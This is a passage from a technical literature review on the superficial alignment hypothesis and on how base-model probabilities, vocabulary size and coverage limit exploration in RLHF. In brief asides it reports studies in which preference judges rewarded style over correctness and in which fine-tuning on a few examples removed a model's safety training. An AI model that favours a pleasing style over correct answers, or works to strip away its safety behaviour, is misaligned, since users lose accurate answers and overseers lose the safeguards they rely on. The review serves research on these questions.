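The best prompts, however, included a GPT-4 summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. The experiment therefore shows that a base model can write an aligned model's answer from an outline, but not that it would choose the same content unaided. The comparison was also lenient because it set the closest of five base samples against an average for the chat model. Lake and colleagues also note that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters and that word overlap is an imperfect measure of meaning.

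Lake and colleagues also examined what alignment leaves out. Llama 2 Chat's answers to the controversial questions were more alike than the base model's and much longer, averaging 412 words against 37. The base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Content that appeared in a base sample but not in the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. The researchers conclude that alignment gathers the useful content of several base answers into one. Such a combined answer is unusual for the base model, even if each part is common. Alignment here therefore did more than select from typical base samples, although it may have added little information.

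### Skills that need more than style

The studies so far relied mainly on open-ended chat, where style counts for a lot. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), instead used tasks whose answers can be graded right or wrong. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. The fine-tuning was all SFT, and they leave RLHF to future work.

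Scores rose roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), a power law in which D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. Under such a law, each added example helps less than the last, but scores keep rising after the first thousand. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting mistakes, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as they added more.

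They also trained Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and tested it on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. It solved 14.7% of them, while the same base model solved 46.5% after SFT on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems side by side, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model 0.24% of the time. A preference judge can evidently reward an answer's style over its correctness. This weakens LIMA's own evidence, which rested on such comparisons. In RLHF, a reward model with the same bias would train the policy towards a pleasant style, whatever problems the base model could solve.

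Rising scores could mean that SFT taught the models to reason or, as Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge, that the models learned to apply more reliably what they could already do. A score based on one answer per question can't distinguish between these explanations, which is why later studies of reinforcement learning use pass@k. In either case, a base model that led on a task still led after SFT with any amount of data, and larger models gained more from extra examples.

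The evidence is clearer that SFT can add facts that pretraining didn't supply, contrary to the strictest reading of the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's knowledge ends. For each event they wrote a question that requires a further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most-streamed song. The base model answered 12% of these questions correctly, and 37% after SFT on the events. A version first trained on multi-step questions rose from 27% to 55%. SFT could add the facts here because the training text contained them, whereas a reward on the model's own samples provides no such text.

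In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A language model's internal layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers froze the internal layers of a Llama-2 base model and trained only the final layer to match the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-Chat. A new final layer can change which tokens the model is likely to produce, but not how it combines information from earlier in the text. They count whatever the new layer can copy from Llama-2-Chat as superficial.

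| Test | Llama-2-7B | With new final layer | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| GSM8K problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The new layer reproduced all of the improvement in safety. Averaged over the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, it also recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of that in mathematics. In one word problem, both the chat model and the base model with the new layer worked step by step and found the correct costs of $204, $160 and $330. The chat model correctly added them up to $694, but the base model with the new layer got $894. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), another token-level study, also suggests that reasoning may be less superficial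 than the earlier work on alignment implied.

These figures are more direct evidence about RLHF than LIMA's, because Llama-2-Chat had gone through RLHF. They also suggest that the safety behaviour on such tests is shallow enough to be removed easily. Chen, Perin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples undid a model's safety training. Reattaching their new layer to a model with compromised safety restored 88% of the effect.

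### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

These studies disagree partly because each has its own idea of what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a number, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. For a task T, a target score δ and weights θ, they define

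C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ}

The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it. The hypothesis includes a target score, which answers Raghavendra and colleagues. A task may need little information to reach 70% and much more to reach 95%, so scores can keep rising with more data even if the first large gain took little data.

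No one can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built some programs that contain a prompt, some that contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and some that contain the weights of a small add-on to the network. They compressed the prompts and examples with the model itself, which takes about log₂(1/p) bits for a text to which the model gives probability p. Text with a high probability therefore takes very few bits.

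The base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French rose from 22.6 to 34.4 with a program of about 500 bytes. The final-layer method of Chen, Perin and colleagues took more bits than other methods and still solved fewer GSM8K problems. The gap they found in mathematics may therefore reflect the limits of that method as well as the depth of the skill.

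To see what each phase of training contributes, Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran the same search on untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of two models. With random weights, no program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, it reached 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. With post-trained weights, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Pretraining made a high score possible, and post-training cut the information needed to reach one by a factor of several hundred.

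The smaller SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, fits the hypothesis less well. The best GSM8K score the search found for its pretrained version was 58.4%, which required a program of 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the model itself at 16 bits per parameter, so the program was in effect a retrained copy of the model. After post-training, the best score was 82.8%.

One possible explanation for that increase is that the search missed better programs for the base model, since every measured length is only an upper limit. Another is that post-training taught the model something new. Its data included the training sets for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which could explain part of both the higher score and the shorter programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared only the final checkpoints of each phase, so their results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of reinforcement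 learning.

### From possible to likely

The effect of RLHF is hard to isolate throughout this literature. LIMA and Raghavendra et al. used only SFT. Most of the evidence that includes RLHF comes from Llama-2-Chat, which Lin et al., Lake et al. and Chen et al. each compared with its base model. Meta applied SFT before RLHF, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of both steps. To isolate RLHF, researchers would have to compare the SFT model with the same model after RLHF.

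The distinction matters because SFT learns from responses supplied from outside the model, while RLHF learns from the model's own. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would never have produced by itself, whereas reinforcement learning with a strong tie to the reference model may only amplify what is already accessible. It adds that this is not a fixed rule, since SFT can also merely elicit existing behaviour and reinforcement learning can sometimes discover new behaviour. But if SFT is mostly superficial on some task, RLHF with a strong KL penalty is less likely to make a deeper change, because it has no outside source of text.

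Even a very short program doesn't mean that RLHF would succeed. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program and ignore the work of finding it. Their prompts could be filled with worked examples from the task's own training data, whereas an RLHF policy has to produce the behaviour in its own samples, usually with no examples in the prompt. With the compression they use, a response that the model gives once in a billion attempts takes only about 30 bits to specify, but a policy would need about a billion samples to produce it.

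## How does a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens limit exploration?

An RLHF policy chooses each token from tens of thousands, so there are far too many possible responses to search blindly. Pretraining makes the search practical by putting most of the probability on a few tokens at each step. Training can then find a good response quickly if that response's tokens are among those few, but may never find it if they aren't. The main experiments on this problem, which date from 2018 to 2024 and began with machine translation, suggest that the base model's probabilities limit exploration much more than vocabulary size does.

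### Text generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of states, actions and rewards. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) apply this to text in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token appended. The episode ends when the policy generates an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, and the policy receives a score for the text only then. Researchers call this a token-level Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next.

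Researchers developed most reinforcement learning algorithms for problems with far fewer actions than a language model has tokens. Google's T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-2 about 50,000 and Meta's Llama 3 about 128,000. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible texts of 20 tokens. A policy that picked tokens uniformly at random would almost never write a sentence, let alone a helpful one.

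A pretrained model has much better odds. Suppose it picks an acceptable token with probability 0.9 at each step, as long as the earlier tokens were acceptable. Then 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its 20-token responses are acceptable throughout. If the probability per step is 0.5, only about one response in a million is. This calculation depends on the length of the response, but not on the size of the vocabulary. At 0.99 per step, 82% of 20-token responses are acceptable, but only 13% of 200-token responses are. The calculation is too strict for real text, because later words can often make up for a poor one, but a small drop in quality per token can still make good responses very rare.

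The entropy of the next-token probabilities shows how many tokens the model is really choosing between. Its exponential is the effective number of choices:

N = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

The effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step, N, is the exponential of the entropy (in nats) of its next-token distribution. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, N is 50,000. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each, N is about 1.7, regardless of vocabulary size.

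### How an update changes one token's probability

Suppose that the policy has to choose a single token, and that token i would earn a reward of r_i. Softmax turns the network's scores θ_i into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

The expected reward is J = Σ_j p_j r_j. Raising θ_i increases p_i at a rate of p_i(1 − p_i) and reduces every other probability p_j at a rate of p_i p_j. Multiplying each change by that token's reward and adding them up gives

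∂J/∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − J)

A token's score therefore changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, estimates this rate from samples, so it gets no information about a rare token's reward until the policy samples that token.

A good but unlikely token can even become less likely at first. Suppose that at one step, ten acceptable tokens each earn a reward of 1 and together hold 90% of the probability, with 60% on the most likely one. The best token earns 2 but has a probability of only 0.001, and all the remaining tokens earn 0. The average reward is then about 0.90. The most likely token's score rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.098, or 0.059, more than fifty times as fast as the best token's, which rises at 0.001 × 1.098, or 0.0011. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best token's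 probability falls even though its score is rising. It can recover once the acceptable tokens hold nearly all the probability, since the average reward is then close to 1 and they have little advantage left, but by then the best token is even rarer.

In a longer response, r_i becomes the average final reward of all responses that continue with token i. The formula also gains a factor for how often the policy reaches that point in the text. Training therefore barely reinforces a good token if the policy is weak and usually fails later in the response. In the 20-token example with a pass-or-fail reward, the push towards an acceptable first token is about 0.012 when each step succeeds with probability 0.9, but about 0.0000005, or 25,000 times weaker, when that probability is 0.5. A reward model that gives partial successes some reward reduces this problem.

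### The dispute over machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) measured how slowly unlikely tokens become more likely during training. They took next-token scores from a trained translation model with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and used REINFORCE to adjust the scores for one position at a time. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were initially most likely, and 0 for all others. They averaged the results over 100 sets of starting scores.

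The target became the most likely token within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number Choshen and colleagues estimate for a real training run. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value for translation models. No lower rate improved the reward at all.

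Meanwhile, tokens that were already likely became even likelier, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. It appeared even when every token earned the same reward. The average update is then zero, but each single update raises the probability of the token the policy sampled, which is usually a likely one. One such update lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85. With the more informative rewards, it fell from about 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 updates, so the policy had practically stopped exploring.

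Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-to-English translation model and measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 30.31 to 30.73, and replacing the reward with a constant 1 raised it almost as much, to 30.72. The model's first choice was already right in about two thirds of positions. Where it was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time, too low to gain much in the simulation. They conclude that reinforcement learning is likely to improve a translation model only where the model is already nearly right.

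The simulation made learning easier than usual because its rewards had no noise and the policy could practise on the same position up to a million times, whereas a real run rarely samples from the same position more than a handful of times. But other assumptions made learning harder. An update at one position could not affect another, so the policy got no help from shared parameters. The simulation also assumed that each position has exactly one best token, whereas most RLHF prompts have many good continuations, and the chance of sampling one of them is the sum of their probabilities.

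Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the translation experiments under more conditions. In one set, they trained the model with rewards on the same collection of texts it had learned from. In the other, they took a model trained on one collection and trained it with rewards on a different one, IWSLT14. The table gives BLEU scores for translations produced by choosing the most probable token at each step.

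| Training | Familiar texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 33.49 | 19.74 |
| Constant reward | 33.53 | 19.74 |
| BLEU as the reward | 33.84 | 22.34 |
| BLEU minus the average reward | 34.20 | 24.31 |
| Five samples compared with one another | 34.52 | 26.98 |
| Supervised training on human translations | – | 28.25 |

On new texts, a constant reward brought no gain, while informative rewards raised scores by up to 7 points, so peakiness can't account for the improvement. On familiar texts, the model had little left to learn, which Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest is why a constant reward did as well as a real one in the earlier experiment. Subtracting the average reward also helped, because it makes below-average samples less likely. BLEU is never negative, so without the subtraction every sampled translation gets some reinforcement. The most effective method compared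 five samples, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that it doesn't exactly maximise the expected reward.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the temperature during training. Raising it from 1 to 1.2 narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, so a token that was 6,000 times as probable as another becomes about 1,400 times as probable. On familiar texts, the higher temperature moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, while the BLEU score stayed about the same. Unlikely tokens can therefore rise in a full network, though a token that leaves the lowest ranks may still be far from the model's first choice.

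On the new texts, BLEU fell as the temperature rose, from 23.27 at 0.8 to 22.34 at 1 and 21.26 at 1.2. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute this to the model's unfamiliarity with the material. A higher temperature is therefore a poor remedy for a weak base model, because it raises the probability of all unlikely tokens, and most of those are bad when the model knows little about the task.

The reply by Kiegeland and Kreutzer disproves the claim that rewards hardly matter, but it supports the claim that reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. They acknowledge that all their methods would fail if the model were randomly initialized, since no sampled translation would earn any reward. Supervised training, where the policy doesn't have to find the right tokens itself, also beat every form of reinforcement learning on the new texts.

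### Shrinking the set of allowed tokens

If the vocabulary is too large to explore, one solution is to forbid most of it. Researchers have done this with a mask that sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the policy samples. A good mask removes tokens that would almost certainly be wrong. But the policy can't discover a response that contains a forbidden token, so a mask that removes useful tokens limits what training can achieve.

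Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Sentence Generation by Vocabulary Prediction*, trained a separate network to predict which words a translation or image caption would need. The policy then chose from only the top 1,000 words for each input, or 500 for the dataset with the smallest vocabulary, both in training and afterwards. On their largest translation dataset, with a vocabulary of 70,668 words, an epoch of reinforcement learning took 231 minutes instead of 636 and used less than half the memory. Translation quality stayed about the same on every dataset they compared.

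Cutting the vocabulary by a factor of 70 reduced the computation needed for training but barely changed how well the policy learned. Much of the reduction came from computing fewer scores at each step. The smaller vocabulary improved learning more clearly when the policy had had little supervised training, although BLEU scores were then very low with either vocabulary. For most datasets, the predictor missed about 5% of the words in human translations. Because it learned from existing translations, it could also leave out a correct but unusual word, even if the reward would have favoured it.

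Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a mask on policies with no pretraining. Given an image and an answer, the policy had to write a question that would lead another model to give that answer. For example, a picture of a black cat and the answer "black" might call for "What color is the cat?" A separate pretrained language model, which couldn't see the image, determined which words the policy could use at each step. For natural photographs, this model was GPT-2, prompted with 100 example questions. The mask removed any word to which GPT-2 gave a probability of 0.0075 or less, which left at most 133 of the 14,810 words in the vocabulary.

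Martin and colleagues ran the same comparison on artificial images of simple objects, with a vocabulary of just 86 words. The table shows how often the question led to the intended answer.

| Training | Artificial images, 86 words | Photographs, 14,810 words |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The same, with a KL penalty towards the general language model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
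| The same, with a mask from the general language model | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Supervised training on example questions, then reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The mask helped a lot on photographs, where learning from scratch had failed almost completely. But a small vocabulary wasn't enough by itself. An untrained policy with only 86 words also did badly, and its questions were strings of unrelated words. The mask helped because it added what another model had learned about which words can follow which, so the policy in effect used part of a base model.

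The KL penalty used the same language model as the mask but didn't raise the score. Martin and colleagues added the penalty to the training loss, so each update pulled the policy's probabilities towards the language model's but left every word available. The mask ruled out improbable words from the first update, which helps a randomly initialised policy because nearly everything it samples is useless.

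The policy also came to depend on the mask. Martin and colleagues tried to train a version that could work without it, using a mask from a language model trained on the task's own questions. On artificial images, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.50 when they removed the mask. On photographs, it fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and the policy then put only 8% of its probability on words that the mask would have allowed. A mask from GPT-2 can also exclude the name of an unusual object that may be the right subject for a question, because GPT-2 doesn't receive the picture as input and may give that name too little probability.

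Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that vocabulary size was a core reason why reinforcement learning was unstable on language models. Their algorithm, NLPO, restricts the policy's choice of tokens with a mask that changes as the policy learns. It periodically copies the current policy and uses the copy to choose the allowed tokens, keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

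In one test, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Its sentiment score was 0.489 without training, 0.602 after PPO and 0.611 after NLPO, so the mask added very little. Stricter masks lowered the score to 0.588 when they kept 50% of the probability and 0.579 when they kept 10%. Across seven tasks, NLPO usually did somewhat better than PPO, especially after supervised training. Ramamurthy and colleagues think the mask helps because it comes from a recent policy, which has learned more about the task than the original model used in the KL penalty.

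They also warn that if the starting policy knows nothing about the task, the mask will remove the wrong tokens. This is a serious problem for a weak base model, because it gives low probability to the tokens it needs. The policy never samples a masked token, so the token can return only if updates based on other tokens happen to make it more likely. The pretrained model was poor at two tasks, describing data from a table and writing a sentence from given concepts. On both, reinforcement learning without prior supervised training taught the policy to repeat parts of its input.

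Another way to simplify the problem is to treat several tokens, or even the whole response, as one action. This leaves fewer decisions to reward, but if the policy still generates text one token at a time, grouping them doesn't change how likely each response is.

### When most of the vocabulary is already out of reach

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that a large vocabulary is much less of a problem in RLHF than these experiments suggest, because the policy starts from a pretrained and supervised model. They measured the next-token probabilities of a Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens after SFT on dialogue. From the second token of a response onwards, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had over 90%.

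They also divided the entropy at each position by its maximum possible value. The plotted values range from roughly 0.14 to 0.28, or about 4 to 18 effective choices. Entropy fell most sharply after the first token, so the policy has more options at the start of a response than later.

If the size of the vocabulary were the obstacle, the simplest algorithms should struggle most. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this by training policies with REINFORCE, treating the whole response as one action. Their strongest version, RLOO, samples several responses to each prompt and scores each by its reward minus the average reward of the others. They compared these policies with ones trained by PPO, which treats every token as an action and trains an additional network to predict the reward from unfinished text. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to reference responses.

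| Task and base model | PPO | RLOO with four samples |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | 29.2% | 43.7% |
| Dialogue, Llama-7B | 32.0% | 64.1% |

The simpler algorithm won in all three comparisons. On dialogue, it also did much better with Llama than with Pythia, two base models of nearly the same size. That fits the idea that RLHF's success depends on pretraining, although the reward models differed too. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing on language involved policies with random or weak starting parameters.

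Ramamurthy and colleagues had found some benefit in treating tokens as separate actions. In their film-review test, the standard setting gave earlier tokens less of the final reward. When they gave every token the full reward, PPO's text became less natural, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 33.8 to 41.0. Their GPT-2 was about sixty times smaller than the models in the later study, so the benefit may apply mainly to weaker policies. The two studies also used different tasks and rewards.

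When probability is concentrated on a few tokens, the policy still often samples an unlikely token, but hardly ever the particular one that a better response might need. If 10% of the probability lies outside the top 16 tokens at each step, about 88% of 20-token responses contain at least one token from outside the top 16. But that 10% is spread over nearly 32,000 tokens, an average of about three in a million for each one.

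The concentration of probability on a few tokens also doesn't show that those tokens are good ones. Ahmadian and colleagues measured how much probability the top 16 tokens held, not whether they included the tokens that the best response would need. Concentration makes search easy in a strong model, but it makes the correct answer hard to find in a model that repeats a common mistake. SFT can help by moving the right tokens into the top few, but it can also narrow the policy's choices around the style of the SFT examples.

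The policy's starting probabilities therefore limit exploration more fundamentally than vocabulary size does. If a developer added 100,000 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and the model gave them a combined probability of one in a million, exploration would hardly change. A useful token with a probability of 0.00001 would still take about 100,000 samples to appear, whether the vocabulary had 1,000 tokens or 128,000. Vocabulary size matters directly when a policy starts from random parameters, because each token's probability is then about one divided by the size of the vocabulary. It also affects the computing resources needed for training, as Hashimoto and Tsuruoka showed. A larger vocabulary can shorten the search slightly, since the same text usually takes fewer tokens.

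Newer training methods also rely on the starting model to narrow the choices. GRPO, which DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1, compares the rewards of complete responses, much as RLOO does. Neither algorithm removes tokens from the vocabulary. Developers can widen the search with a higher temperature or an exploration bonus.

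## How rare can a good response be before training fails to find it?

There is no fixed probability below which training fails. In theory, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the probability of a good response, so the limit depends on how many samples a developer can generate. In experiments with pass-or-fail rewards, one model learned a behaviour that it had at first produced in 3.5% of its samples, while a smaller model that started at 0.3% barely improved. But another model learned a task after solving only 6 of 2,000 training problems, with 64 attempts at each. Models that never produced the right response learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards. Rewards for partial progress can help a model learn from a low starting rate, but someone has to be able to specify what counts as progress.

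### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the difficulty of the search with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = max π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The coverage coefficient is the constant C from Song and colleagues' definition of coverage, applied to the optimal policy π*. It is the largest factor by which training has to multiply the probability of any response to any prompt. If a good response starts with probability 0.001 and the optimal policy gives it probability 0.5, the coefficient is 500. This is also roughly the number of responses a developer must draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance.

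Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses the model samples from the number that a person or program scores. A simple RLHF run combines the two. Methods such as online DPO, which train on fresh pairs from the current policy, score whatever that policy produces, so both numbers can grow with the coverage coefficient. An algorithm designed to explore unfamiliar responses can need far fewer scores. For one such algorithm, XPO, the number of scores doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently.

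The cost of sampling is harder to escape. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of

min{C_cov, exp(1/(2β))}

samples to learn a nearly optimal policy, unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible responses. This form of the result assumes rewards of at most 1 and a model with enough adjustable parameters.

The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. A policy rarely samples that response unless its parameters point almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm can either guess parameters, which takes exponentially many guesses in the number of parameters, or sample from the reference model until the good response appears, which takes about C_cov samples.

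The theorem guarantees a long search only when the KL penalty is light, since exp(1/(2β)) is only about 148 at β = 0.1. The coefficient itself can't exceed exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at this setting, so a one-in-a-billion response stays rare even under the optimal policy, and a policy that never finds it scores almost as well on the objective. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that good responses are easy to find or that the penalty leaves little to gain from finding them.

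Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to the theoretical minimum. It draws many pairs of responses from the reference model but gets scores only for pairs that differ in ways the earlier pairs don't cover. The number of samples it needs still depends on coverage, but the number of scores doesn't. Foster and colleagues say the algorithm extends readily to human comparisons, because it scores responses in pairs. For a weak base model, such a method would save human labour but not computing power.

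Changing the training loss to encourage exploration isn't enough to match SpannerSampling. A proof that relies on a common conjecture about which problems computers can't solve quickly shows that no algorithm can be efficient in both the number of scores it needs and the computation it uses if it explores only with policies from the family it is training. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because it filters samples as the model generates them.

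### Exploring one step at a time

The coverage coefficient can become enormous for long responses because the factors for individual tokens multiply. If the optimal policy only doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 steps, the whole response becomes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely.

Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm can exploit this difference if it can return to a partial response and try other continuations, a process they call multi-turn exploration. Their algorithm works backwards, first learning which final tokens are best for a collection of informative partial responses, then using this to learn the step before, and so on to the start. The number of samples then depends on the largest factor at any one step, here 2, rather than on the factor for the whole response. A step can be longer than a token, such as a lemma in a proof.

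This reduction depends on the strong assumption that the optimal choice of each token follows from a simple linear formula applied to known features of the text so far. The assumption lets the algorithm judge a partial response it has hardly tried. Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because the algorithm's other requirements are much higher than SpannerSampling's. All of their algorithms treat the network's internal layers as fixed and adjust only a final linear layer.

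### Why pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage

A developer who wants a base model with good coverage might pick the one with the lowest pretraining loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why that can be a mistake. They define a coverage profile:

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N]

Here π is a source of good responses, π̂ is the pretrained model, and P is the probability over responses drawn from π. Cov_N is the share of good responses that are at least N times less likely under the pretrained model than under π, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to do well with about N samples. They say the link to reinforcement learning is less well understood, though some form of coverage is thought to be necessary there too.

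Pretraining loss depends on the same ratio but averages its logarithm. When the good responses come from the training data's own distribution, a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π̂). Coverage depends on the ratio's extreme values, which are hard to infer from that average.

Suppose model A gives every good response half the probability it should. Its KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, and drawing twice as many samples makes up for the error. Model B gives 95% of good responses about the right probability but makes the other 5% about 160,000 times too rare. Its KL divergence is about 0.55, so it has the lower loss, but Cov_N at N = 1,000 is 5% for B and zero for A. A developer who hopes to reinforce one of the responses that B makes too rare would be better off with A.

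Length makes the loss still less informative. The KL divergence of a response is the sum over its tokens, so it usually grows with length. The general guarantee that connects the two measures is

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

If a model's loss is 0.01 too high per token, the KL divergence of a 1,000-token response is 10. To guarantee that Cov_N is at most 0.1, N would have to be about 10⁴⁴. Real models can do far better than this guarantee. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to problem length, but coverage didn't get worse.

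Rare responses can also dominate the loss. If a certain response appears on average once in 10,000 training examples, a dataset of 1,000 examples may not contain it. A model that fits this dataset exactly gives the response zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The model's coverage is still excellent, because it misses only one good response in 10,000.

In the graph-reasoning experiments, the KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes worsened. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N, which is the relevant case when good responses are rare.

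Pretraining is still a good way to build coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it reduces the KL divergence, and without the same dependence on length. This is because the logarithmic loss heavily penalises a model for assigning far too low a probability to a response in its training data. But that data must contain good responses. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how rare they are, and it doesn't apply if there are none.

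Developers can't calculate the coverage profile directly, because they don't know the true probabilities behind their training data. When a program can check answers, pass@k at large k is a practical substitute.

### One correct response

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how many rewards a policy-gradient algorithm needs when each prompt has exactly one correct response. The algorithm receives a reward of 1 if the policy produces that response and 0 otherwise, so the setting is closer to RLVR than to RLHF. If the base model gives the correct response probability α, the number of reward queries needed to raise it to 1 − ε is, up to logarithmic factors,

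(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The margin γ measures how clearly the model's features separate the correct next token from the others. When α is small, 1/α dominates the query count, so a response that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many queries. Provably, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

This rate is manageable only if α isn't too small. A policy that picks each token uniformly at random from k options produces a particular response of N tokens with probability k^(−N). If the base model barely does better than that on some prompt, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the response's length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe such prompts as outside the base model's support, even though the probability of a good response isn't zero.

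Average performance after training depends on how the base model's probability of giving a correct response varies across prompts, which the likelihood quantile summarises. To bring the error rate below 5%, for example, training has to succeed on about 95% of prompts, so the result depends on the base model's probability of answering correctly on the hardest prompts within that 95%. A base model can solve most prompts easily and still have a very low likelihood quantile if it does no better than chance on the rest.

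A process reward stops the number of queries from growing exponentially with the length of the response. A checker reports after each token whether the response is still correct, so the policy can learn the first token before finding the second. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a response of 20 tokens, the policy has to try at most 640,000 possibilities instead of about 10⁹⁰. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length and also depends on a token-level version of the likelihood quantile.

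In a small experiment, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tracked prompts for which the model's probability of giving a correct response started near zero. Training with process rewards raised the average probability, but training with outcome rewards left it at zero.

These results cover the worst case in a simplified model. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, like Foster and colleagues, keep the features fixed and train only a linear layer. A network that can change its features might transfer more from easy prompts to hard ones, but the theory gives no reason to rely on that.

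### What survives in RLHF

Since most RLHF prompts have many acceptable responses, the natural replacement for α is their combined probability. The coverage coefficient behaves the same way. Suppose a million answers would satisfy a user and each has a probability of one in a billion, so their combined probability is 0.001. An optimal policy that spread half of its probability evenly over those answers would make each one 500 times as likely, the same increase as for a single answer that went from 0.001 to 0.5.

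The search time is therefore still proportional to 1/α, but α is often much larger. The exponential growth with length also matters less for ordinary writing, since longer texts can be acceptable in many more ways. It remains a serious problem when the requirements are narrow, as in requests for a valid proof, a working program or a fact that nearly all of the training data gets wrong.

A reward model also helps by giving mediocre responses partial credit. Unlike a process reward, though, it gives the finished text a single score, which doesn't show which part was better.

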